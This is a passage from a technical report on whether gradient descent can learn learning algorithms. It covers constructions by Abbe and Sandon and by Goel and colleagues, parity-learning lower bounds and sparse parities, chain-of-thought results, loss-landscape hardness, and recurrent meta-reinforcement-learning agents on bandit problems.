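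This wastes half of the examples regardless of their content, so the rest follow the same distribution as before. The network therefore needs about twice as many examples as the original algorithm. A second random bit supplies randomness to algorithms that need it. Once a counter in memory reaches the required number of examples, the circuit stops changing the algorithm's memory and makes the network output the algorithm's predictions. For parity with 100 bits, the memory would hold 100 examples of 101 bits each and a 7-bit counter, and training would take about 200 examples.

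Finn and Levine's theorem guaranteed only a match with the target algorithm's final predictions. In this construction, the memory weights go through the same sequence of states as the target algorithm's memory, so SGD carries out the algorithm's steps. But the learning consists of changes to weights, so the network is not an inner learner.

### Size and noise

The network in this construction has polynomial size but is still very large. Its output is the sum of the signals on the open paths. Each signal is tiny because it passes through several units that cube it, and four cubings turn 0.1 into 10⁻⁸¹. To make the output exactly 1 or −1, the circuit opens the same huge number of paths at every step, using spare memory bits to make up the total. Abbe and Sandon calculate that this requires at least 10⁷⁹ memory parts, whatever the problem. They add that raising the input to the power 11/9 instead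 of cubing it would reduce the minimum to around 1,000.

The exact cancellations are also fragile. If a closed path carries a small signal instead of 0, a little gradient leaks through, the weights drift, and the leak grows. A second theorem shows that the network still matches the target algorithm's accuracy in the limit of large n, even with an arbitrary error of up to 1/(n²t) in every weight at every step, where t is the number of examples.

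This needed a different memory, in which the nonlinear function is now flat in a small region around 0, so that a slight leak has no effect. The circuit writes to each memory part only once, because repeated flips would amplify any error. Throughout the learning phase the network outputs 1/2, halfway between "don't know" and "yes", so that it is wrong whether the label is 1 or −1. With squared error, the slope at an output of 1/2 is −1 if the label is 1 and 3 if the label is −1. The designer scales the step so that the first case adds w to a weight w, giving 2w, and the second subtracts 3w, giving −2w. A doubled size therefore marks a part as written, and the sign records the label. The network stores every example, using one memory part for each combination of step, input position and bit value. With 100 bits and 1,000 examples, that makes 200,000 parts. The circuit does all the learning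 at the end, so the intermediate states of the target algorithm no longer appear in the weights.

The tolerance is less generous than it looks. For the proof to work, the errors in any one weight must add up to less than about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁶ over the whole of training. A bound of 1/(n²t) per step guarantees this only when n is above 10²². The learning rate in this version is about 2 × 10⁸³, to make up for the minute signals, and the theorem counts that as a constant. (Larger amounts of noise do defeat SGD, and the case of parity will show why precision matters so much.)

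Abbe and Sandon conclude that any proof that SGD on polynomial-size networks fails at some efficiently learnable problem must add further restrictions, for instance on the starting weights or the noise. They don't suggest that anyone should train a network built this way.

### The hard-coding objection

Goel and colleagues object that the designer has to write the target algorithm into the starting weights. They explain that random weights would not form the algorithm's circuit by chance, because a circuit has separate gates for every step of a computation, even where a program would just repeat an instruction. Gaussian elimination is a few lines of code, but its circuit grows with the amount of data, and the probability that random weights form that circuit shrinks exponentially as the dataset grows.

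Abbe and Sandon's paper already contains a partial reply. The designer need not choose an algorithm at all, because the network can emulate a procedure that searches for one:

1. List every program of at most log log n bits.
2. Train all of them side by side on nᶜ examples, for a fixed number c, and interrupt any program that takes more than nᶜ steps on an example.
3. Test all of them on nᶜ further examples.
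4. Keep the classifier from the program with the best score.

Any particular program has a fixed length, so it will be on the list once n is large enough. The designer only needs to know an upper bound on the time and the number of examples that some good algorithm needs. Abbe and Sandon also describe a version that doesn't require a bound on the number of examples. That network counts its mistakes and uses the next example for learning whenever the count reaches a perfect square, and for prediction otherwise.

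When n is one million, log n is about 19.9 and log log n is about 4.3 (in base 2), so such a network compares only the 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 programs of up to 4 bits. To include one-byte programs, n would have to reach 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. A limit of log n bits would also keep the search polynomial and would allow about a million programs of up to 19 bits, but no ordinary programming language can express Gaussian elimination in 19 bits.

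So the reply is mathematically correct but irrelevant to problems of any realistic size. Goel and colleagues raise a different objection, that the search is itself a learning algorithm that someone has to build in, and a more complicated one than elimination. The search is also an optimiser under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, since it compares candidates by an explicit score. But the designer put it there, so it isn't an example of training that produces an optimiser.

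### A small rule repeated many times

Goel and colleagues wanted a network that could learn the algorithm from random initial weights. They proposed reusing the same weights throughout the network, as a program reuses its instructions, so that only a few weights determine what it computes.

A convolutional layer applies one small network to every patch of a grid. Goel and colleagues use a large grid and a five-layer network that takes in a patch of 3 × 3 cells and computes a new value for the middle cell. The network is also recurrent, so the whole operation repeats many times with the same weights. There may be trillions of units, but the number of shared weights doesn't depend on the amount of data or the running time.

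Turing machines suit this arrangement because each step is local. The machine reads the cell under its head, writes a symbol there, and moves the head to a neighbouring cell, leaving the rest of the tape unchanged. A rule that uses only a cell and its neighbours can therefore carry out the step. The base-3 digits of each cell's value encode the symbol, whether the head is there, the state of the machine, and whether the network is storing data or computing. A machine with s states needs about log s + 4 digits per cell. Siegelmann and Sontag's network, by contrast, needed more digits as the tape grew longer.

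The training data are stored in an ordinary layer in front of the grid. This layer has one row of weights per example, all starting at 0. SGD fills the rows in order, because under the shared rule the gradient reaches only the first empty row. The network outputs 0 for every input during this phase. Bits and labels are written as 1 and −1, and the slope of the loss for each weight in the row is −18 times the label times the input bit. The learning rate is 1/54, so one step sets the weight to 18/54 = 1/3 of the label times the bit. For example, an input (1, −1, 1) with label −1 becomes the row (−1/3, 1/3, −1/3), followed by −1/3 for the label itself. After a dummy example fills the last row, each new input makes a machine head appear in a corner of the grid, and the Turing machine runs on the stored examples and that input until it has a prediction.

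This case combines what the report calls learning in the weights and learning in the activations. The weights store the data, but the learning algorithm runs from scratch in the activations each time the network makes a prediction. After training ends, the algorithm runs with all weights fixed, as an inner learner does, though its examples come from the network's first layer rather than from the network's input.

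### Turing-optimality

Goel and colleagues introduce a standard of success called Turing-optimality, which compares a learner with other learning algorithms. One could instead ask a learner to match the best polynomial-size network for the data, but no efficient algorithm can always do that if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert) exist. There are also far fewer programs than networks to compete with, because a learning algorithm's source code may take kilobytes while a large model's weights may take terabytes.

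For every fixed s and k, a Turing-optimal learner must do almost as well as the best program that has at most s states and runs in time (2dm)ᵏ on m examples of d bits. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must return a classifier whose error is at most ε higher than that of the best program's classifier. It may use more than m examples, as long as the number grows polynomially in d, m, 1/ε and 1/δ, and it must run in polynomial time. If any algorithm efficiently PAC-learns a class of functions, a Turing-optimal learner does too.

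Their network reaches this standard in two stages. First, they show that for every program with s states, some setting of the shared weights makes the trained network compute exactly what the program would. They draw each shared weight at random from a finite list of 384s + 5 values, so a random draw has some chance of hitting the right setting. Second, they train many classifiers, each starting from new random weights, and use a validation set of examples left out of training to choose which one to keep. They couldn't use the training examples to choose, because a program that merely memorised them would classify them all correctly.

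There are about 10,000s² shared weights, so the number of restarts is on the order of s^(cs²) for some constant c. This number does not depend on d or m, so it is constant for a fixed s, and the whole procedure can count as polynomial. An earlier version of the paper gave the number of weights as proportional to s, which led to the lower figure of s^(cs), and one corollary in the corrected version still uses that figure.

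With ten states, a million shared weights each take one of 3,845 values, so the chance of drawing one particular setting is 1 in 10 to the power of 3.6 million. That estimate is pessimistic, since other settings may work just as well. The validation set grows only with the logarithm of the number of restarts, but the bound in the proof still requires about 7 billion examples to choose among so many classifiers with an error of at most 5 percentage points. The learner must also work without knowing s. The simplest version, which tries all values up to a limit, reaches ten states only with at least 10¹⁰ additional examples. Goel and colleagues say their constants are much too large to be meaningful in practice.

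### What gradient descent contributes

This procedure searches for the program by restarting with new random weights, and it uses the validation set to choose among the results. SGD plays no part in the search. The algorithm sets the learning rate of the shared weights to 0, so they keep their random starting values throughout each training run, and gradient descent changes only the front layer, where it stores the data. Goel and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that they use gradients "in a way that is far from making local greedy progress on an objective". They suspect that some exhaustive search may be unavoidable for algorithmic problems, but they leave open whether a nonzero learning rate would work better in practice.

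The hard-coding objection therefore does not apply to this result, since nobody has to supply the algorithm. But random trial and error replaces the designer, and the result does not show whether gradients lead towards a good program. Goel and colleagues also concede that a network selected on one parity problem may contain an algorithm that works only for that problem, not for parity in general. To find a reusable algorithm, they would test each random setting on several problems and keep the one that does best on average. They warn that programs found by this kind of search would be hard to interpret, and risky to use if they behave unexpectedly.

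Searching through all programs is a much older idea than these networks. Leonid Levin's universal search, from 1973, applies to problems whose solutions are easy to check. It runs all programs side by side, gives shorter ones more time, and stops when one produces a correct solution. It is slower than the best program for the problem by only a constant factor, but that factor doubles with each extra bit of that program's length. Goel and colleagues describe a similar method for learning, already folklore, that runs every Turing machine up to a certain size on the training set and picks the one that does best on a validation set. This method is Turing-optimal and uses no neural network.

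Plain enumeration takes far less computation still. The machines in Goel and colleagues' proof have three tape symbols and five possible moves, so a machine with ten states has 30 entries in its table of rules and 150 possibilities for each. That makes 150³⁰, or about 10⁶⁵, machines, which is too many for any computer to search but far fewer than 10 to the power of 3.6 million. The network does show that standard components, random starting weights and SGD can carry out such a search. Goel and colleagues also see one advantage over ordinary programming languages, in which a random string of text would almost never compile.

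Universality also extends to the search for weights. If an algorithm of any kind can find good weights for a given network on a classification task, then there is an enlarged version of the network on which ordinary gradient descent reproduces those weights and their outputs. In principle, then, redesigning a network can always overcome difficulty in training it. Like Abbe and Sandon's theorem, this result starts from an algorithm that already works. It gives no reason to expect gradient descent on the original network to find the good weights by itself.

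### Programs that gradient descent did find

Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) provide evidence on the question these theorems leave open. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, they used gradient descent to train small networks from scratch and obtained exact programs for addition, multiplication and the simulation of Turing machines. However, the networks learned from much more than labels.

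Each network controls an agent on an unlimited grid of symbols. The agent reads the symbol in its current cell, writes a symbol there, and moves. A hand-designed expert program performs the task on some inputs, and the network receives a trace of what the expert read and did at every step, but not of its internal state. Training adjusts the network to predict the expert's next action.

The network's own state is a list of numbers h. Each symbol x has a matrix A[x], and reading x replaces h with A[x]h. Two more matrices for each symbol turn h into scores for what to write and where to move, and the network takes the highest-scoring option for each. This can express any program with a finite number of internal states. If h has a single 1 marking the current state and 0 everywhere else, A[x] only has to move the 1 to the position of the next state. The grid provides the unlimited memory, so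 the network doesn't need unlimited precision.

| Task | Traces in training | Longest input in training | Longest input in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 25 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits |
| Decimal addition | 250 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits |
| Binary multiplication | 100 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits |
| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits |
| Simulating Turing machines | 75 | 5 symbols | 500 symbols |

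The researchers set the maximum input lengths in the tests, and the networks did not fail at those lengths. To pass the arithmetic tests, a network had to match the expert's every action, including on numbers made of one repeated digit. Such numbers are an important check because an earlier network, the Neural GPU, could add random binary numbers 100 times longer than those it trained on but failed on some with regular patterns. Papazov and colleagues got similar results on binary arithmetic with standard recurrent networks, so the success does not depend on the particular design used in these tests.

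The most relevant case here is the simulator, a universal interpreter that takes a description of a Turing machine and an input, both written on the grid, and runs the machine. The network has 4,335 weights. After training on traces from five machines, it ran five others correctly without retraining. The researchers also extracted discrete programs from the trained networks and proved them equivalent to the expert for inputs of any length. The equivalence of the networks themselves depends on further assumptions, which the researchers checked empirically.

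Gradient descent can therefore find a universal program, and 75 short demonstrations can be enough. Here it set all the weights that determine the program, whereas in Goel and colleagues' procedure it never changed them. But an expert who already has the algorithm must demonstrate it step by step. Abbe and Sandon put the algorithm into the starting weights, and Papazov and colleagues put it into the training data, leaving the network to work out only the internal states. The network's size also closely matches the expert, since by the paper's formula 4,335 weights correspond to a state of 15 numbers, and the expert interpreter has 15 states.

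They give a theoretical reason for using traces. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no method can identify every computable function from examples of inputs and outputs alone, however many there are. Traces avoid this barrier. Goel and colleagues' theorem doesn't conflict with Gold's, because it requires only low error compared with programs of limited size and running time. But earlier work by Papazov and Flammarion showed that, when only certain inputs are valid, no algorithm can learn every such agent from polynomially many traces of polynomial length. The successes with gradient descent are experimental results on five tasks, and no theorem establishes which other programs it would find.

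None of the five programs is a learning algorithm that takes labelled examples and predicts new labels. The interpreter could run Gaussian elimination, but someone would first have to write it on the grid.

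## Parity functions: where gradient training fails and a simple algorithm succeeds

Gaussian elimination can find which bits a parity function depends on from slightly more random examples than there are bits, while ordinary training can fail with far more. Abbe and Sandon made images of 13 × 13 squares, coloured each square black with probability 1/2, and labelled each image by whether the number of black squares was odd or even. They trained a randomly initialised network with three hidden layers on 1,000 of these images. The network learned the training labels but did no better than guessing on new images, whereas elimination would have needed fewer than 200 of the training images to find the rule.

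The theorems cover every network of polynomial size, whatever its starting weights, as long as training uses averaged gradients with limited precision. A single failed run would prove much less, because another network or a longer run might have succeeded.

### Why averaging hides the subset

Writing the bits as 1 and −1 instead of 0 and 1 makes a parity function the product of the bits in the hidden subset. For the subset {1, 3}, the label is x₁x₃.

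Suppose a learner guesses a subset and tests it by multiplying the guessed parity by the true label and averaging over all inputs. If the guess is right, the product is always 1. If it is wrong, the product is the parity of the bits that belong to only one of the two subsets. That parity is 1 for half of all inputs and −1 for the other half, so the average is exactly 0. A guess with nine of ten positions right therefore scores the same as a guess with none right. As Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) note in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, the learner can't tell from the score which positions in a wrong guess are correct.

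A gradient can measure more than guessed subsets, but a similar limit applies. Let f(x) be the network's output, y the label, and half the squared error the loss. The slope for a weight w, averaged over inputs, is

E[f(x) · ∂f/∂w] − E[y · ∂f/∂w],

where E stands for the average. The first term doesn't involve the labels. All the information about the subset is in the second term, which is the correlation between the labels and one particular function of the input, g = ∂f/∂w. By a standard identity (Parseval's), the squares of g's correlations with all the different parity functions add up to the average of g². If g stays between −1 and 1, that total is at most 1. So g can correlate strongly with a few parities or weakly with many, but not strongly with many.

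With N equally likely candidates, the typical correlation is therefore at most about 1/√N, or about 3 × 10⁻⁸ if the hidden subset can be any subset of 50 bits. Gradient descent moves the weights almost identically whichever subset is the true one, and a little noise or rounding hides the difference. Each example's gradient carries information about the subset, because the label multiplies g(x) at full size, but that information is lost when the contributions of many examples cancel.

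### Cross-predictability and the bound

Abbe and Sandon measure this effect with a quantity they call cross-predictability. Draw two functions F and F′ independently from the distribution of possible targets, average their product over the inputs, square the result, and average over the draws:

CP = E_{F,F′} (E_X F(X)F′(X))².

If the target is always the same function, CP is 1. For parities on uniformly random inputs, the inner average is 1 when both draws give the same subset and 0 otherwise, so CP is the probability of drawing the same subset twice. When the subset contains exactly k of n bits, the function is called a degree-k monomial, and CP is 1 divided by the number of such subsets. For 50 bits, CP is 1 in 19,600 for subsets of size 3 and about 1 in 10 billion for subsets of size 10.

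Their theorem concerns gradient descent that averages over m fresh examples at each step and adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. If the two labels are equally common, then

P(correct prediction) ≤ 1/2 + (JF/σ) · (1/m + CP)^(1/4).

JF, the "junk flow", is the learning rate times the length of the average gradient, summed over all steps of the same training run with random labels. It measures how far gradients push the weights when there is nothing to learn. It depends on the network and its starting weights but not on the target function, and it is polynomial if the network size, the number of steps, the learning rate and the largest allowed slope all are.

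The proof compares a network trained on true labels with one trained on random labels. At each step, their average gradients differ by an amount that depends on CP and m, and the noise masks most of that difference. The two networks therefore end up with nearly the same distribution of weights. The network trained on random labels is right half the time, so the one trained on true labels can't do much better.

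Suppose JF/σ is 10 and the batches are so large that 1/m is negligible. For k = 10, the bound on accuracy is 53.1%. For k = 3, it is above 100%, so it rules out nothing. Even for k = 10, the bound is uninformative unless each batch contains more than 160,000 examples, because 1/m is too large for smaller batches. The theorem is more useful for describing what happens as n grows. With polynomial resources and noise that isn't too small, full gradient descent can learn random degree-k monomials if k stays constant, but not if k keeps growing with n.

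Abbe and Sandon prove a stronger result for parities over arbitrary subsets. For large enough n, accuracy stays within 2^(−n/10) of 50% when training takes fewer than 2^(n/10) steps, even if the variance of the noise is as small as 2^(−n/10) and the learning rate and slopes are as large as 2^(n/10). Elimination could round away noise that small if it were in the labels.

The result holds for any starting weights that don't depend on the hidden subset. It also applies to a particular parity learned from random weights, at least for typical subsets, because random weights are distributed the same way across all positions, so no subset of a given size is easier to learn than another.

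The theorem doesn't rule out a network that learns Gaussian elimination, because it is about finding one hidden subset by changing the weights. In meta-training, a network would receive a whole dataset D and a new input x*, and the target would be the same function of D and x* for every task. A single target has a CP of 1, so the bound places no limit on learning it. Abbe and Sandon conjecture, but haven't proved, that training from random weights fails whenever the target has a negligible correlation with random networks. Elimination might well fall under that conjecture, since its prediction is itself a parity of roughly half the labels in D.

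### Batch size and precision

Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* that the apparent division between SGD and full-batch gradient descent in these results depends on how precisely the computer calculates an average, relative to the number of examples in it. They consider mini-batch SGD, which averages slopes over b fresh examples at each step. Every slope lies between −1 and 1, and the computer rounds the average to a multiple of a precision ρ, possibly in the less favourable direction.

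If bρ is below 1/8, SGD on a suitably prepared network can simulate any method that learns from examples, with an arbitrarily small loss of accuracy. If b is much larger than (log n)/ρ², SGD on any network of polynomial size, with polynomially many steps, is no stronger than statistical query learning. SGD can match statistical query learning at any batch size.

With eight bits of precision, ρ is 1/256. The first result then requires batches below 32. The second requires batches well above 65,536 × ln n, times an unspecified constant. For inputs of 1,000 bits, that is about 450,000 times the constant. Nobody has settled what SGD can do with batch sizes between these limits, such as 1,000.

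The first limit comes from counting. Each example in a batch contributes 1/b to an average, so if the network asks a yes-or-no question of every example, the exact average is a multiple of 1/b. As long as the error is below 1/(2b), rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact number of yeses. Abbe and colleagues use such counts to extract a single example:

1. Start with an empty string. Count how many examples in a fresh batch begin with it, and how many of those have a 1 at each later position.
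2. If exactly one example begins with the string, the counts spell out the rest of that example.
3. If several do, add a 0 or a 1 to the string, with probabilities proportional to their counts, and repeat with a new batch.
4. If none do, try another batch with the same string.

The label is one of the bits, and the extracted example has the same distribution as one drawn directly. Extracting it takes a number of batches roughly proportional to n. To put a question into a gradient, the designer can use a model such as f(x) = 1 − w·Φ(x), where Φ(x) lists the answers for input x and w starts at 0. The model initially predicts 1 for every input, so only examples labelled 0 produce errors. With a learning rate of 1, one step sets w to the batch average of Φ, with the examples labelled 1 counted as zeros. A different starting output does the same for examples labelled 1. Once the network has extracted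 enough examples, it can run elimination or any other algorithm on them.

The second limit comes from sampling error. The average over a random batch typically differs from the average over the whole distribution by about 1/√b. When this difference is far smaller than ρ, rounding removes the effect of the particular examples and leaves only the population average.

Full-batch gradient descent can use the same counting method if ρ is below 1/(8m), where m is now the size of the whole training set. For 1,000 examples, 13 bits of precision are enough, and for a million, 23 bits. So full-batch training is universal too if its arithmetic is precise enough. Abbe and Sandon's negative result applies because their batches can grow far too large for the counting method to work at their noise level.

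The positive results require purpose-built networks. Abbe and colleagues stress that their constructions look nothing like current deep learning and don't explain its success. The negative result is more relevant to practice because it also covers ordinary networks.

### Sparse parities

Gradient training can learn parities when the hidden subset is small. Barak and colleagues trained standard networks on parities of 2, 3 or 4 bits out of 10, 20 or 30. They tried 15 network designs with batch sizes from 1 to 1,024, three kinds of random starting weights and three losses. In every combination, at least one learning rate led to perfect accuracy on 8,192 test examples within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs. Transformers also succeeded, but less reliably with small batches.

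Accuracy usually stayed close to guessing for a long time and then rose abruptly. Barak and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that this was random search finally hitting on the right subset. Random search sometimes succeeds almost at once, but none of a million runs did. How long a run took depended mainly on its starting weights, not on which examples it received. For small problems, the number of steps grew roughly as a power of n, with an exponent that depended on k, whereas an undirected search over weights would take exponentially long in n.

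A single ReLU unit with three inputs shows where the hidden progress comes from. Let its weights all be 1 and let the label be x₁x₂. The unit is active for the four inputs in which at least two of the bits are 1. Averaged over all eight inputs, the label-dependent part of the gradient step raises the first two weights by 1/4 of the learning rate and lowers the third by the same amount. The average gradient therefore separates the relevant positions from the irrelevant one before the unit can predict the label. Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap, and prove that SGD can amplify it until the network finds the subset. The gap shrinks as n and k grow, so detecting it takes more examples or more steps. They also prove that an idealised network has an error of 49% or more for nearly all of training, even though its weights improve throughout.

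This agrees with the earlier bound, which allows gradient descent to succeed for constant k, but the computation needed still rises steeply with k. Under a fixed amount of noise, statistical query methods need on the order of nᵏ queries, which for 50 bits is 125,000 when k is 3 and about 10¹⁷ when k is 10. About 34 random examples carry enough information in principle to pick out one subset of size 10, so a lack of data isn't the obstacle. The experiments covered only small problems, and the growth rate got worse as n increased.

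Elimination's advantage depends on clean labels. If even a small fraction of labels are wrong, the equations contradict one another and elimination fails. Researchers believe that every algorithm then needs a number of steps that grows as n to a power proportional to k, which would make SGD close to optimal.

### Learning from intermediate steps

Training also becomes much easier if the data show intermediate results as well as the final label. Suppose the hidden subset contains 10 of 50 bits. Computing its parity takes nine multiplications of two values each. If the training data include all nine results, the network can learn each multiplication separately instead of having to learn the parity of all 10 bits at once.

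The first step is to find which two of the 50 bits give the first intermediate result. There are 1,225 possible pairs, and on random inputs only the right one correlates with that result. Later steps can also use earlier results, but even the last step has only 58 values to choose from, which make 1,653 pairs. Without the intermediate results, the network has to find the right subset among about 10 billion.

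Kim and Suzuki (2024) proved in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* that transformers can benefit in this way. (A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer.) Their proof arranges the partial parities in a tree, where each value is the product of a pair of values one level below. Each value correlates perfectly with the product of its own pair and only weakly with the product of any other pair, so the gradient can find the right pair.

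The idea also applies beyond parity. Wies and colleagues (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, argued that it holds for models that turn one sequence into another. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, extended the claim of universality to models that produce one token at a time, and used parities to study how long a chain of thought needs to be.

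These results don't contradict the negative theorems, which assume that the final label is the only feedback. Partial parities make training easier, but to write them out for a hidden subset, someone must already know the subset or have found it by another method, such as elimination. The expert traces in Papazov and colleagues' experiments also made training easier by using data that was harder to produce.

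### Changing the inputs

So far the inputs have been uniformly random. In *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent*, Karchmer and Malach (2025) ask what gradient descent can learn if it must succeed for every distribution of inputs, as PAC learning requires. Their answer involves random features, functions drawn at random before training. A learner that uses them adjusts only their weights in a sum.

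A theorem shows that if mini-batch SGD with limited precision can learn a class of functions for every input distribution, then a sum of polynomially many random features can closely approximate most functions in the class. Sums of random features can't do this efficiently for parities, so SGD with limited precision can't learn parities for every input distribution. The theorem doesn't cover SGD with fine precision, which can extract examples and run Gaussian elimination.

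The bound on the "polynomially many" features is roughly the 24th power of a quantity that grows with the number of steps times the number of weights. If that quantity were a million, the bound would allow 10¹⁴⁴ features. The comparison shows that both methods fall on the same side of the line between polynomial and exponential, but it doesn't suggest that anyone could replace a trained network with random features.

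Karchmer and Malach remark that random parities are not hard for gradient descent "in the distribution-specific case". Taken literally, this conflicts with Abbe and Sandon's theorem, since the uniform distribution is a specific distribution and parities are hard on it. But Karchmer and Malach also write in their introduction that parities are extremely difficult under uniform inputs and much easier under biased ones. Their remark makes sense if it means only that some distributions make parities easy.

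Biased bits can make the hidden subset much easier to find. Suppose each bit is independently 1 with probability 95% and −1 with probability 5%, so its average is 0.9, and the subset has 10 positions. We can test whether a bit belongs to the subset by multiplying it by the label and averaging over examples. If it belongs, it cancels out of the product, leaving nine bits, and the average is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. If it doesn't, the product has eleven bits and the average is 0.9¹¹, or about 0.31. Around ten thousand examples are enough to classify all 50 positions this way, without searching through subsets. With uniform bits, both averages would be 0, so the test wouldn't work.

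The cross-predictability of these functions rises from 1 in 10 billion to about 1 in 26. Part of the increase comes from the labels no longer being balanced, but the individual positions now also carry a usable signal. With the same bias and a much larger subset, both averages would again be close to 0. The hardness therefore depends on both the parity functions and the distribution of inputs.

### Hard targets without bad local minima

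*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can be hard to train even without bad local minima, which are points where no small change to the weights reduces the loss although better weights exist elsewhere. A common explanation for failed training is that gradient descent gets stuck at such a point.

Tree tensor networks are a simplified relative of neural networks. Values enter at the leaves of a tree, and each node combines the values from its branches with an operation that is linear in each value separately. Such a network can express any logical formula that uses each variable once. This includes every parity, so the usual theorem on statistical queries applies, and gradient descent can't efficiently learn the class of functions these networks express.

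Yet for any target the network can express, a local minimum is also a global minimum if its weights are as small as possible for the function they compute. Even without that condition, there is always a path to lower loss along which the loss never rises. Furman and colleagues checked their two main theorems with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The results assume squared error and a tree-shaped network, and the researchers give counterexamples in which relaxing the theorems' conditions produces bad local minima.

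They suggest that saddle points cause the difficulty instead. At a saddle point the loss is flat, but it eventually falls in some direction. For the parity of all n bits, they examine the point where every entry in every node is 1/2. They say the network there has "halfway" learned the target, although it gives odd and even the same score for every input. Within a small distance r of this point, the loss can fall by at most a constant times r^(n/2+1). For 64 bits the exponent is 33, so moving a distance of 0.1 lowers the loss by at most 10⁻³³ times the constant, if 0.1 is close enough for the bound to apply.

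This is a geometric counterpart to the argument about averages, since a nearly flat loss gives gradient descent almost no information about which way to move. But Furman and colleagues haven't proved that training ends up near this saddle, or that such saddles are the reason parities are hard in general.

### Worst cases and natural data

These negative theorems all show that training fails on some members of a class of functions, or on typical draws from a particular distribution. A class can contain parities and also many functions that are easy to learn, so we can infer very little about how well a network will do on photographs from the fact that it can express parities.

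Abbe and Sandon don't expect low cross-predictability for typical tasks with images or sounds. They give an informal argument for this, without measurements. The objects in a picture correlate with whether it was taken outdoors, which correlates with whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A random network is likely to compute something slightly related to that pixel's colour, so gradient descent has an initial correlation to build on. However, they suspect that training from random weights would fail on some other problems with simple algorithms, such as deciding whether certain graphs without short cycles are connected. Parities are rare in natural signals but central to error-correcting codes.

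High cross-predictability doesn't guarantee success either. Suppose the target is usually a completely random function and occasionally a constant one, always "yes" or always "no". The constant functions keep the cross-predictability fairly high, but no efficient method can learn the random ones.

To explain what learnable tasks have that parities lack, Furman and colleagues point to local correlation, a property proposed by Malach and Shalev-Shwartz in earlier work on functions computed by tree-shaped circuits. Local correlation means that the results of intermediate steps correlate with the final label, so training could find the early steps from the labels alone. Parity on uniform inputs completely lacks this property, because the parity of any smaller part of the subset has no correlation with the label.

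## Recurrent agents that keep learning after their weights are frozen

The limits on learning parity apply to networks that learn by changing their weights. An inner learner learns through changes in the network's activations instead, so researchers can test for one by freezing the weights and checking whether performance still improves. The oldest examples of inner learners are recurrent networks.

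### Fixed-weight learning

Cotter and Conwell proved in 1990 that a recurrent network with fixed weights can approximate a network whose weights change as it learns. The changing weights are numbers that a rule updates, so a larger network can store them as activations and apply the rule itself. Like Siegelmann and Sontag's proof of Turing-completeness, this result is about what a network can express.

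In 2001, Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell used gradient descent to train a recurrent network that could keep learning with its weights frozen. They trained it on a series of functions from one family. At each step, it received a new input x, along with the correct output for the previous x, and predicted the new output. It had to infer the current function from the previous answers alone. After enough training, its predictions for each new function improved as it received more examples, even though its weights stayed constant.

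In 2016, *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues) extended this method to reinforcement learning, in which an agent takes actions and receives numerical rewards rather than correct outputs. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to increase the total reward. In both papers, the agent was a recurrent network that received its own past actions and rewards as inputs.

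### Why a hidden task requires memory

Both groups began with bandit problems, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). The agent repeatedly chooses among several arms, each of which pays 1 with some fixed probability and 0 otherwise. It doesn't know the probabilities, so it has to divide its pulls between exploring the arms and exploiting the one that looks best.

Suppose an agent plays games of 100 pulls on two arms. Each arm has its own probability of earning a point, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 at the start of each game. An agent that ignores its past results averages 50 points, whichever arm it pulls. An agent that knew the better arm from the start would average about 67. To average more than 50, an agent must base its choices on earlier actions and rewards. If the weights stay fixed during a game, only the activations can carry that information. So if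 outer training raises the average above 50, it has produced a network that learns in its activations.

Rewarding the agent for the whole game also makes exploration worthwhile. Suppose one arm is known to pay 55% of the time, and the other arm's probability could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal likelihood. With one pull left, the known arm is better, because the unknown arm pays 50% of the time on average. With two pulls left, trying the unknown arm first is slightly better. If it pays, its estimated chance rises to 2/3 and the agent stays with it. If it doesn't, the agent switches to the known arm. The expected total is 0.5 + ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 0.55, or about 1.108, against 1.1 for pulling the known arm twice. An agent that maximises total reward will therefore explore whenever doing so raises the expected total, without being programmed to explore.

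Theorists call such problems partially observed because part of the situation (here the payoff probabilities) is hidden from the agent. Duan and colleagues trace this treatment of unknown environments to the control theorist Feldbaum in 1960. He pointed out that dynamic programming, which works backwards from the final step, could in principle compute the best policy, though this is usually impractical.

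### RL² and its scores

Duan and colleagues used a recurrent network with 256 gated recurrent units, which can learn when to keep a stored value and when to overwrite it. At each step the network received the state of the environment, its last action, the reward for that action, and a signal indicating whether an attempt had just ended. Its activations persisted through repeated attempts at one task and were reset before the next. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained the weights.

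The researchers compared the trained network with algorithms that people had designed for bandits:

- The greedy method pulls the arm with the best average so far.
- Thompson sampling draws a plausible payoff probability for each arm, given the results so far, and pulls the arm with the highest draw.
- UCB1 adds a bonus to each arm's average, which is larger for arms it has rarely pulled.
- The Gittins index gives each arm a score that includes the value of learning more about it. Pulling the arm with the highest score is optimal for an endless game in which later rewards count for steadily less.

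| Arms | Pulls | Random | Greedy | Thompson sampling | UCB1 | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 77.1 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 402.8 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

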